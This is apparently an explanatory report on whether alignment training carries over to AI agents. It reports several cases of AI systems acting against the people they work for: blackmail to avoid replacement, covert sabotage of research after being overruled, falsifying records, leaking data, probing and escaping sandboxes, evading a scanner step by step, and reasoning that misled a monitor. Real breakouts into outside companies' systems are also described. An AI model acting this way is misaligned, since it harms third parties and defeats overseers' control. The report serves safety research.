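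Broader training helped when it included the feature that separated the two goals, and including it in 2% of the levels was enough to make a large difference. Thousands of new platform layouts had not helped at all. Developers of a general system would have to guess which of the many things that stayed constant in training will matter later. They would also need to hold back some of the situations that would reveal a wrong goal, so that they could use them for testing. In the discussion of *Broadening the training set for alignment*, one participant calls this held-out set "the whole hard part".

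## Chat models' alignment training when the models act as agents

Developers now connect large language models to email, files and other software so that the models can work as agents. But much of the models' alignment training still consists of conversations. Several experiments published in 2026 tested whether models that learn to behave well in conversation also behave well when they use tools. The results depended heavily on what the training examples taught.

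### Training on conversations

Developers first train a model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a vast amount of text. This pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any text, including stories about hostile robots. Fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training, turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on conversations with good answers to make those answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers use these choices to train a second model to score answers, usually with the formula that Brown and Young applied to pairs of objects in mazes. They then train the chat model to produce answers that score highly.

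Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that good answers to short prompts are weak evidence that an agent is safe. An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that passes information to the model and carries out its commands. Many safety tests leave out the scaffold and consist of questions about what the model would do in a situation described in a few sentences.

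In one example, a model reads in a questionnaire that its company will retire it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and is asked whether it would. An agent in the same position would receive lunch plans, a fire-safety policy, file listings and a colleague's cheerful email about tomorrow's upgrade. It would have to infer that the upgrade means its replacement, and nobody would list copying as an option. It would also act through many small commands, each of which might look harmless, and adapt to their results. The scaffold may add a memory and instructions to plan, which change how the model reasons.

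Some of the evidence Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite is indirect. For example, a scaffold raised a model's success rate on an arithmetic puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%, but this concerns what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. Other experiments they cite are more direct. Chat models usually refused harmful requests, while agents built on the same models often carried them out. In another experiment, RLHF made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. They call this evidence preliminary and say that the usual size of the gap between chat and agentic behavior is unknown.

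Most alignment training rewards single answers to short prompts, much like those in questionnaires, so its effects may not carry over when a model acts as an agent. Training inside a scaffold should help, but customers can connect a model to scaffolds that its developer has never seen. Questionnaires are still useful, since a model that says it would copy itself deserves attention, but a model may copy itself even after saying it wouldn't.

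### The blackmail test

In a test that became well known in 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 access to fictional emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead, according to Anthropic's description, which Willison quotes in *Agentic Misalignment*. Anthropic then tested 16 models, including some from other developers. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs.

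*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's longer report, considers three explanations. The company's alignment training might have rewarded such behaviour by accident, its training to improve the model's skills might have encouraged it, or the alignment training might have left a gap, so the model fell back on habits from pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues think the gap was the main cause. At the time, the vast majority of Anthropic's alignment data was chat without tools.

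The researchers suspect that the model treated the emails as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story would. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if it had partly dropped the character that alignment training had taught it. It still misbehaved often when the AI was called Claude, so losing this character cannot be the whole explanation.

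### Training on near-copies, advice and principles

Most of the experiments on fixing the problem used Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted temptation in scenarios much like the tests. The rate fell only to 15%.

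The researchers then generated new responses to such scenarios with extra instructions, such as to act openly and respect rules, and removed the instructions before training. The AI in these transcripts behaved just as well as before but was more likely to explain its ethical reasons. Training on them reduced the rate of misbehaviour to about 3%, and a larger set reduced it to about 1%. Neither set of near-copies reduced misbehaviour in a broader automated assessment. Training on near-copies of a test also makes the test less useful, because a model can pass it while still behaving badly elsewhere.

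In another dataset, the user faces the ethical problem rather than the AI, which gives advice. In one conversation, a security expert for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to do more without human approval. The AI discusses the trade-offs and leaves the decision to the people responsible for the grid. With only 3 million tokens of such conversations, the model did about as well on the tests as with 85 million tokens of near-copies, and it did better in the broader assessment. The quality of the answers was crucial, since the rate was 19% when Kutasov and colleagues skipped the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the company's principles.

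They also trained base models on documents about these principles, which Anthropic calls Claude's constitution, and on stories about AIs that behave well. They then gave the models ordinary chat training.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Rate before | Rate after | Broader assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copies, good conduct only | 30 million | 22% | 15% | No separate result |
| Near-copies with ethical reasons | 29 million | 22% | 3% | No improvement |
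| Near-copies with ethical reasons | 85 million | 22% | 1% | No improvement |
| Advice to users | 3 million | 22% | About 1% | Best of the models compared |
| Constitution documents and some stories | Over 300 million | Over 60% (blackmail only) | 25% | Better on every measure |

The last row isn't comparable with the others because it counts only blackmail and the training started from a model with less alignment training. A collection with more emphasis on stories reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The broader result for documents was measured with a shortened version of the assessment on a smaller model that also received further chat training. In that model, the benefit lasted through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour.

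Kutasov and colleagues also tried a simpler change. They added descriptions of tools to ordinary chat exercises, and behaviour on the tests improved slightly faster, even though the model never needed the tools.

The advice data resembles the tests in subject, though its format is very different because the AI only talks and the dilemma belongs to someone else. The researchers began by describing the behaviour that worried them, an AI taking extreme action to advance its own interests, and asked a model for relevant principles and scenarios. The data's success therefore shows that what a model learns from chat can carry over to its behaviour as an agent when the subject is similar. It is weaker evidence about problems that the developers haven't thought of.

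### OpenAI's test of midtraining

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, found much less transfer with a different collection of documents. It tested midtraining, an extra stage between pretraining and the later training for skill and behaviour. OpenAI made three versions of a model the size of its o4-mini. One trained on 340 million tokens about AIs that chose a good action, one trained on the same amount about AIs that chose a bad action, and one skipped midtraining. All three then learned reasoning through mathematics, coding and similar tasks. OpenAI left out safety training so that it would not obscure the effect of the documents.

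The three versions, trained on good examples, bad examples or neither, ranked in the expected order on multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents. The differences were smaller on questions from an AI safety textbook. In a more varied set of chat tests, the good-example and bad-example versions mostly scored alike, and both did at least as well as the third version. Average scores did not differ significantly in the agentic tests, which included coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating.

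One odd result was that the version trained on bad examples behaved better than the one trained on good examples on one chat test about concern for human well-being. OpenAI suggests that training on examples of misbehaviour may help a model recognise it and so learn more from later training, but says it has no good explanation. It also says that 340 million tokens may have been too few and that other kinds of documents might work better.

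### Two lessons from the same examples

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) explain in *Model Spec Midtraining* why training on conversations alone may teach a model the wrong lesson. Suppose an assistant says in many conversations that it prefers cream cheese to Brie. It could have this preference because it likes affordable things, because it likes American things, or only because of its taste in cheese. The conversations fit all three explanations, so they don't determine which one a model learns from them.

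Their method trains the model on documents that explain the intended rule before training it on the examples. They trained two copies of a small Llama model, one on documents linking the cheeses to affordability and the other on documents linking them to America. They then trained both copies on the same cheese conversations. Afterward, the first copy's answers favored affordable art and transport, and the second copy's answers to political questions were more pro-American.

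They then wrote principles about self-preservation and applied the method to two open models from Alibaba. They trained the models on documents about the principles and on single chat exchanges. The models then acted as email agents that discovered they might be replaced and could prevent this by harmful means.

| Model | No treatment | Chat examples with written reasoning | Documents, then chat examples |
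|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The figures are average rates of misbehaviour. The combination worked better than either part alone. But with enough chat examples that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B's rate fell close to zero with or without the documents. Li and colleagues therefore warn that the advantage may not last when developers use a lot of reasoning training.

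The wording of the principles also affected how often Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. It did so in 20% of cases after training on bare rules, 12% when the rules came with more detailed sub-rules, and 2% when they came with explanations. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports that, in a similar method used on Gemini 3 Flash, the chat stage instilled the chosen traits robustly, including in unfamiliar settings.

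### Bad and good behaviour that spreads

Training a model on a narrow task can also have unintended effects on its behavior elsewhere. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original, according to a Japanese summary, Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*. Some answers called for AI to enslave humanity. In *Emergent Misalignment*, an earlier paper on the effect, giving the code a harmless purpose, such as a security lesson, prevented the spread. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar effect in Llama-3.3-70B,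 whose rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7% after training on risky financial data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the spread as broad but uneven across questions.

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether good behaviour spreads in the same way. They wrote realistic conversations that call for traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. These made up 5% of the data in a reinforcement learning run, and the rest was standard. They trained a comparison model on standard data alone, with the same amount of computing. The model trained with the new conversations did better on 44 of 53 tests that other researchers or teams had built independently, by 9.1 percentage points on average. The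 improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the decline was significant on 3.

In their most demanding experiment, the researchers limited the new conversations to health, and the resulting model improved on 17 of 19 tests on other subjects. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding problems rose from 0.136 to 0.400, a large gain, though it still cheated often. When the researchers kept the full set of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the chosen traits, they found no significant improvement on a representative set of tests. Since the subject matter was the same, the reward was evidently responsible for the gains.

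Part of the improvement could reflect caution, because the refusal rate on the alignment tests rose from 13.2% to 23.9%. But on questions that neither model refused, the new model did better on 19 of 20 tests. It also did better on 14 of 16 tests based on real user data, though by only 3.6 points on average, which may be a more realistic estimate of the benefit in ordinary use.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also fine-tuned their model to give bad medical advice. Its score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, while a comparison model's score fell by 0.36. The comparison model had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, so any long run of reinforcement learning might have made the drop smaller.

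### Whether the results conflict

| Study | Training | Models | Most distant test | Result there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | Advice in chat | Claude Sonnet 4 | Agents tempted to do harm | 22% to about 1% |
| OpenAI | Documents about good or bad choices by AIs | o4-mini-sized model | Agents tempted to scheme or cheat | No significant difference |
| Li and colleagues | Documents about principles, then chat | Two Qwen models | Agents facing replacement | 68% to 5% and 54% to 7% |
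| Jagadeesh and colleagues | Rewards for good traits in health conversations | OpenAI model | Cheating on code | Score up from 0.136 to 0.400 |

Two details make OpenAI's negative result easier to reconcile with the others. OpenAI left out safety training, whereas Li and colleagues found that training on documents works best when chat examples of good behaviour follow. And in one of OpenAI's chat tests, which was adapted from the blackmail scenario, the version trained on good examples behaved better than the one trained on bad examples.

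Anthropic's documents greatly reduced blackmail even when only ordinary chat training followed. They explained principles at length, while OpenAI's mostly described an AI making a choice in a particular scenario, which may explain why the results differed. The later training also differed, because OpenAI's models were then trained for skill, while Anthropic tested whether the benefit lasts by using reinforcement learning for harmlessness, which pushes behaviour in the same direction as the documents. Anthropic reports improvements in every model since Claude Opus 4.5, all of which were also trained for skill, but it changed several parts of their training at once, so it is still unclear whether the benefit of document training alone lasts through extensive training for skill.

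The studies also differ in how their tests depart from the training data. Kutasov et al. and Li et al. moved from chat to agents but stayed close to the subject of self-preservation. The health experiment changed the subject matter too, and its success gives some support to Beren Millidge's view that alignment generalises well.

Developers mostly assessed their own models. Anthropic and OpenAI designed the training, chose the tests and reported the results. Outsiders cannot repeat work on unreleased versions. Li and colleagues worked partly within Anthropic's research fellowship, but they used open models and published their code. It is mildly reassuring that OpenAI published a negative result and that Anthropic admitted its first fix did little.

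### Four more failures in summer 2026

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute, the company Theorem and the research programme MATS looked for new failures in 14 models from six developers, using simulated scenarios. An AI auditor played the people and software around each agent. In most scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 classified the results of 20 runs per model.

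**Covert sabotage.** In one test, a research team wanted to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the team's agent, objected and was overruled. It then secretly gave the training program a file of zeros instead of the data it needed, so the run finished normally but removed nothing, and it reported success. Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs and Kimi K2.6 in one, while the other ten models tested never did. Many of those ten interfered without permission but told the team, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 runs.

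**Assisting fraud.** The founder of a failing company asked an agent to tidy up records that revealed a $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 altered or created misleading records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Opus 4.6 in 8, Opus 4.8 in 1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. GPT-5.5 also failed in the opposite direction in one run, when it warned the investors from the founder's laptop after he had told it to stop.

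**Motivated mislabelling.** Models had to judge whether an AI in a transcript had followed its operator's instructions. In every transcript, the AI had refused for ethical reasons, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt said that developers would use this label to train such refusals away, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of cases. When the prompt said that developers would instead train against the "compliant" label, it did so in 3.3%. The rates for Claude Mythos Preview were 85.6% and 16.7%. The GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi models that the researchers highlighted had rates between 1% and 15% in the first condition, but the transcripts concerned issues that Claude models often treat as morally important. Defining the labels more strictly greatly reduced the errors, as did letting models decline, although Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label in 26.7% of cases when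 it could decline.

Claude Opus 4.5 worked as an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic that was about to publish a misleading safety result. The model raised the problem with managers, who told it to drop the matter. After the company published the result, Opus 4.5 tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. It then coached a hesitant employee to blow the whistle, giving her evidence and helping her word a post to researchers at other companies. Lynch and colleagues had no reliable way to count such coaching. They counted leaks by the models themselves, which were rare. Opus 4.7 leaked confidential information in three runs, and no other model did so more than once.

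These rates are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. The researchers searched for failures and revised the scenarios while testing particular models, so a low rate may only mean that they hadn't found a version that makes the model fail. The samples are also small. Even for an identical scenario, no failures in 20 runs is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence.

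Opus 4.5 had a perfect score of 0% on the earlier tests, yet it coached an employee to disclose confidential information, which shows how little those tests cover. Most of the new failures by Claude models came from moral objections rather than self-preservation. Training a model to reason about ethics could remove the motive for blackmail but leave moral motives in place, or even strengthen them, though Lynch and colleagues did not test this. Google's Gemini sabotaged research for similar reasons, so the problem isn't specific to Anthropic's training.

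Some perfect scores are also weaker evidence than others. Anthropic says every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score, but it trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies of the tests. Sonnet 4.5 may have behaved well partly because it recognised the test. When researchers suppressed its internal representations of being evaluated, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. Anthropic did not train Opus 4.5 or later models on the near-copies, so their scores are better evidence that good behaviour carried over from different training, at least to this kind of scenario.

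## Long-running agents in 2026

The agents that misbehaved in Lynch and colleagues' tests were acting in simulations. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that agents had crossed boundaries in real systems during runs that lasted hours.

### Results meant for Slack

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model designed to work unsupervised for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. While OpenAI's staff were using it in a limited, monitored deployment, it began to behave in ways that the company's tests had not revealed.

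In one evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions say to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the contest's instructions. Its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it ran, should have blocked the submission, but the model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and submitted its results.

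OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six successive record entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the contest. The harm was slight, and the other participants benefited, but OpenAI could no longer keep the result private.

Earlier models usually stopped when blocked and went back to the user. On this task, they gave up on the GitHub submission. Evaluators who design tests around such models have little reason to continue long after the first failed attempt. An evaluation of the new model that ended after 20 minutes would have shown it staying inside its sandbox. A longer run can therefore be a distribution shift even when the task, tools and instructions stay the same. OpenAI now recommends that evaluations match real use in trajectory length as well as kinds of task.

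### Approving one action at a time

Many safety controls for AI assistants examine each action separately, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. OpenAI's second example shows how a long-running agent can get past such controls. While working on a problem, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions. These were private, but it tried to obtain them. When a scanner blocked its first attempt, it got around the scanner in several steps, each of which could look acceptable by itself.

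The model wrote that it was trying to get past the scanner, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, the text a model produces before it acts. Anyone reading the whole session could have seen this, but a control that judged one command at a time could not detect it.

OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the observed failures into new evaluations, and trained the model further. It also gave users a better view of long sessions and built a monitor that reviews the model's whole trajectory. If the monitor detects signs that the model is bypassing a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume the work if the alarm is false.

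OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well over long runs, and that further training to remember them helped the new model stay aligned for longer. The company gives no figures for this effect and does not claim that forgetting caused the GitHub submission. The model may have remembered the Slack instruction but given it less weight than the contest's rules.

To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. That rating seems too lenient for one missed command, which would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop on its machine and did no damage only because it timed out. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.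 These results are encouraging, but the replays came from the same failures that had guided the repairs. Success on familiar scenarios can reveal little about others, as Anthropic found when it trained on near-copies of its blackmail test.

### Security tests that reached real companies

The day after this report, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of another test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In response, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations in six of those runs.

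The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which involve breaking into a machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had misunderstood each other. Neither had checked every connection before the tests. The prompt also did not limit where the models could look for the flag, which would have been harmless in a sealed environment.

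A second search in August found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the first had missed. Anthropic described it in a longer assessment in September, after scanning about 481 million transcripts and finding no other cases as serious. These were the four incidents:

| Model | What it took the systems to be | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines belonging to the exercise | Took control of an outside system and read one person's details |
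| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company taking part in the exercise | Downloaded user data and deleted an account |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulated internet | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database |
| Internal research model | A sealed replica of the internet | Broke into one outside system, then stopped when it recognised a real company |

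In three of the four cases, the model had failed to solve the exercise or could no longer reach its target. The internal model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and recognised that the task was now impossible. It tried to end the task, but the command did not work. The model tried seven more times to end the task, but also looked for other machines.

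The office of US Representative Casar complained in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident then known had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it. The January case strengthens this criticism because it took about seven months to find.

### What Mythos 5 made of the evidence

In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models had said that their surroundings were simulated. In September it withdrew this judgment and admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on their statements. It now thinks the models were misaligned in two ways. They interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they were willing to risk harm to finish a narrow task.

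Mythos 5 provides the clearest evidence of the first. Early in its run, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "not okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Anthropic later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the run, without the context. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, but during the run the model had clearly treated evidence this way in only about 1% of its actions.

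When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors over the transcript, the model's written reasoning misled the monitor into treating the actions as though nothing real was at stake. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions with the reasoning included and about 50% with it removed. In OpenAI's second example, by contrast, the written reasoning revealed the agent's purpose. A monitor that reads a whole trajectory needs a way to check the agent's account against the evidence.

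### An unfamiliar situation or trained persistence

One explanation for the incidents is that nothing had prepared the models for their situation. They had been given a false statement about the internet, a mixture of real and fictional clues, and sometimes an impossible task. Anthropic had never tested a security exercise with such mixed signals and no solution within its limits. If this is the whole explanation, a model with accurate information should behave well.

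The other explanation is that training rewards a model for finishing tasks despite obstacles, so it would cross boundaries in any situation. If so, giving the model better information should make little difference, the same behaviour should appear in ordinary work, and changing the training should change the behaviour even in the same situation.

Anthropic tested how evidence affected the models' behavior by restarting them partway through their transcripts with some of the evidence changed. Just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing its package, signs that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. When Anthropic added a line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, though in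 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

Opus 4.7 already knew that it had found a real company, so proof of this had almost no effect. Information about permission did:

| Information added | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 continued to engage with the company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company was real | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
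| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

When the internal model's instructions allowed it to end a broken task without penalty, it did so in every rerun within four turns of losing its target.

These results count against the simple forms of both explanations. If false beliefs had been the only problem, strong hints should have made Mythos 5 more careful. If the models had persisted regardless of circumstances, an explicit prohibition or a permitted exit would not have stopped them.

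Even a clear instruction could become less effective within a few turns. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the named systems were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40% when it had taken three turns since. This resembles OpenAI's finding about long runs, but the model is unlikely to have simply forgotten the reminder after only three turns. Its own recent activity seems to have led it to return to its plan.

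Training experiments give the second explanation more support. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that the company deliberately trained on 80 environments open to reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the task as intended. The model became willing to take harmful actions to succeed. In a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, it carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight of Anthropic's production models never did. Training therefore made a large difference in the same situation, but this training rewarded cheating, which is not quite the same as persistence.

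A second comparison involved Mythos 5 itself. Anthropic had prepared exercises in which a task was impossible and the model earned reward only for accepting this, but left them out of the final version, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy. It later resumed training from a checkpoint midway through the original run, using a larger set of such alignment exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the resulting model averaged about 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 about 4.1. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake.

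The behaviour also appeared outside security tests. In simulated software and data-engineering jobs that could not be finished inside the sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, never did. The UK's AI Security Institute also reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in a test that deliberately gave it internet access, so a connection left open by mistake cannot explain every case.

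Still, Anthropic found no single cause in its training. Mild forms of biased reasoning appeared in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% late in it, so this training did not seem to be reinforcing them. Anthropic suggests a possible link between the two explanations. Many training environments are simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one is usually right. In about 0.025% of training episodes, Mythos 5 used this assumption to excuse reckless or dishonest acts on mock websites. Such a habit does no outside harm in training, just as running to the end of the level worked for the CoinRun agent until the coin moved.

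The most likely explanation is that training left these models too ready to continue, and that this led to a break-in when the task was broken and the surroundings were misleading. But the evidence has gaps. The reruns started from transcripts that already contained many of the model's earlier steps. In the simulated tests, a model that called its surroundings fake was correct, and the program running the tests was designed to provoke bad behaviour.

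Researchers could run a cleaner experiment by training two copies of a model that differ only in whether they earn reward for persisting past obstacles. Both copies would then get solvable and impossible tasks, in familiar and unfamiliar settings, with the same clear limits. The training is responsible if the copies differ even in familiar settings. If both respect the limits there but break them equally often in unfamiliar settings, the cause is the novelty of the setting.

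METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed to investigate the four incidents with access to transcripts and staff. Its report of 5 November 2026 on the speed of Anthropic's research is separate from that investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

The internal model's decision to stop may have been luck. When Anthropic reran the model from the moment it recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. The same model can behave well or badly by chance in the same situation, so a single run is weak evidence of how it usually behaves.

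Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this kind of inconsistency. They ran models on the same task many times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance is how widely the results scatter around their average. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

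incoherence = variance / error

It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its errors vary but its average result is correct.

For coding tasks, the researchers recorded a 1 for every software test that the model's code passed and a 0 for every test it failed. The error is the average squared distance from a perfect row of 1s. Suppose a task has two tests, and two agents each fail half of them overall:

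| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Always passes | Always fails | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent B | Passes half the time | Passes half the time | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The error rate alone does not distinguish these agents, even though running them again can fix only Agent B's mistake.

For multiple-choice questions, the model gives each option a probability, and the main formula becomes:

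error = KL(y ‖ f̄) + E[KL(f̄ ‖ f)]

Here y is the set of probabilities that puts everything on the correct answer, f is the model's set of probabilities in one run, and f̄ is an average of f over the runs. E is the mean over runs, and KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term corresponds to bias² and the second to variance. Two other ways of dividing the error gave similar results.

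The tests covered science questions (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions about AI safety. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. All date from 2025 and are far weaker than the agents in the incidents. Hägele and colleagues generally took at least 30 samples per question.

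### Longer reasoning and larger models

For every model and task the researchers measured, incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so difficulty could explain this. To check, they split the runs for each question at that question's median length. The longer runs were substantially more incoherent, although both groups were about equally accurate. This rules out differences between questions as the only explanation, but it does not show that length causes incoherence, because a run that goes wrong early may also take longer.

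Telling a model to reason for longer improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that a larger budget gives models more chances to notice and correct mistakes. Averaging the answers from several runs also helped, and variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of runs. But averaging can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting an account.

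Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on all groups of MMLU questions, but size had a mixed effect on incoherence. On easy questions, the larger models' remaining errors were less incoherent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. Incoherence can rise while a model improves because it is the share of error that comes from variance. If bias² falls from 0.30 to 0.10 and variance from 0.20 to 0.15, the error halves but incoherence rises from 40% to 60%.

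The researchers found this pattern more clearly in an artificial task. They trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function:

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

The matrix A sets the shape of the bowl, and b is its lowest point. Each network then had to continue from its own previous steps. Larger networks ended closer to the lowest point, but their systematic error (bias) fell much faster than their inconsistency (variance).

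### What inconsistency means for wrong goals

The CoinRun agent failed consistently, running past the coin in level after level. *The Hot Mess of AI*, presented at ICLR 2026, predicts that failures on long and difficult tasks will more often be erratic. Some are expected to resemble industrial accidents, while the steady pursuit of a wrong goal is considered less likely. A more capable model is therefore not necessarily more consistent.

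But the measure compares the results of separate runs, so it is a poor guide to how purposeful any one run is. Mythos 5 spent hours, and most of its nearly 1,900 actions, trying to publish its package. If other runs of the same exercise had ended harmlessly, the difference would still count as variance. Simple inability also counts as bias, because a model that can never solve a certain problem makes a consistent error even if it has no wrong goal.

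Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the distance between the model and its training objective and the distance between that objective and what the developers wanted. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks. Where developers reward the wrong thing, they expect it to dominate as models improve, because greater skill reduces the other errors but not this one. In a spring 2026 review, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments it used for reinforcement learning, for faults that included broken tasks and rewards a model could earn by cheating.

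## Why a wider task leaves more to cover

A verifier can check every input that an ACAS Xu network can receive, but nobody can do this for a robotaxi or an agent with internet access, largely because they can face far more situations. The number of situations is easy to work out. What follows from it is less clear, because a system doesn't have to treat every situation as a separate problem.

### Counting situations

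Suppose an engineer describes street scenes with 12 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it is raining, whether it is dark and whether a school bus has stopped. Each condition doubles the number of possible combinations, so 12 conditions give 2¹² = 4,096. Twenty conditions give just over a million, and 30 give just over a billion.

An agent also acts over time, and with b choices at each of T steps it can follow bᵀ trajectories. Ten choices at each of 20 steps give 10²⁰. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions in the run where it published its malicious package, and even two choices at each step would give about 10⁵⁷² trajectories. Most of these would never occur, and many differ in ways that don't matter, but a tester has to know which ones those are to skip them.

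An open task has no complete list of conditions. An engineer might list a broken traffic light but miss a power cut that darkens many lights at once, like the one that overloaded Waymo's remote staff in San Francisco. Coverage is the share of possible situations that have been tested, so it can't be calculated without a complete list. A developer who has tested 4,000 of 4,096 listed scenes has covered 98% of the list, but the list may include only a small part of what can happen on a street.

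An agent's own actions also change what it meets next. For the tomato sorter, the error in use was an average over a fixed distribution Q. For an agent, the distribution depends on the agent's own rule f:

R(f) = E over Q_f of ℓ(f(x), y)

An update that changes f also changes Q_f, so records from the old version are not a proper sample of what the new version will meet. Maier, Maier and David (2025) describe the same effect on a larger scale in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. A recommendation system changes what its users like, and developers then train the next version on those users' behaviour. Maier and colleagues expect such effects to grow as AI systems gain influence, but consider the research too preliminary to build on.

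### Small error rates over many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time, the steps are independent, and any mistake ruins the task. It would complete a 1,000-step task about 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). To complete the task 99% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.999% of the time.

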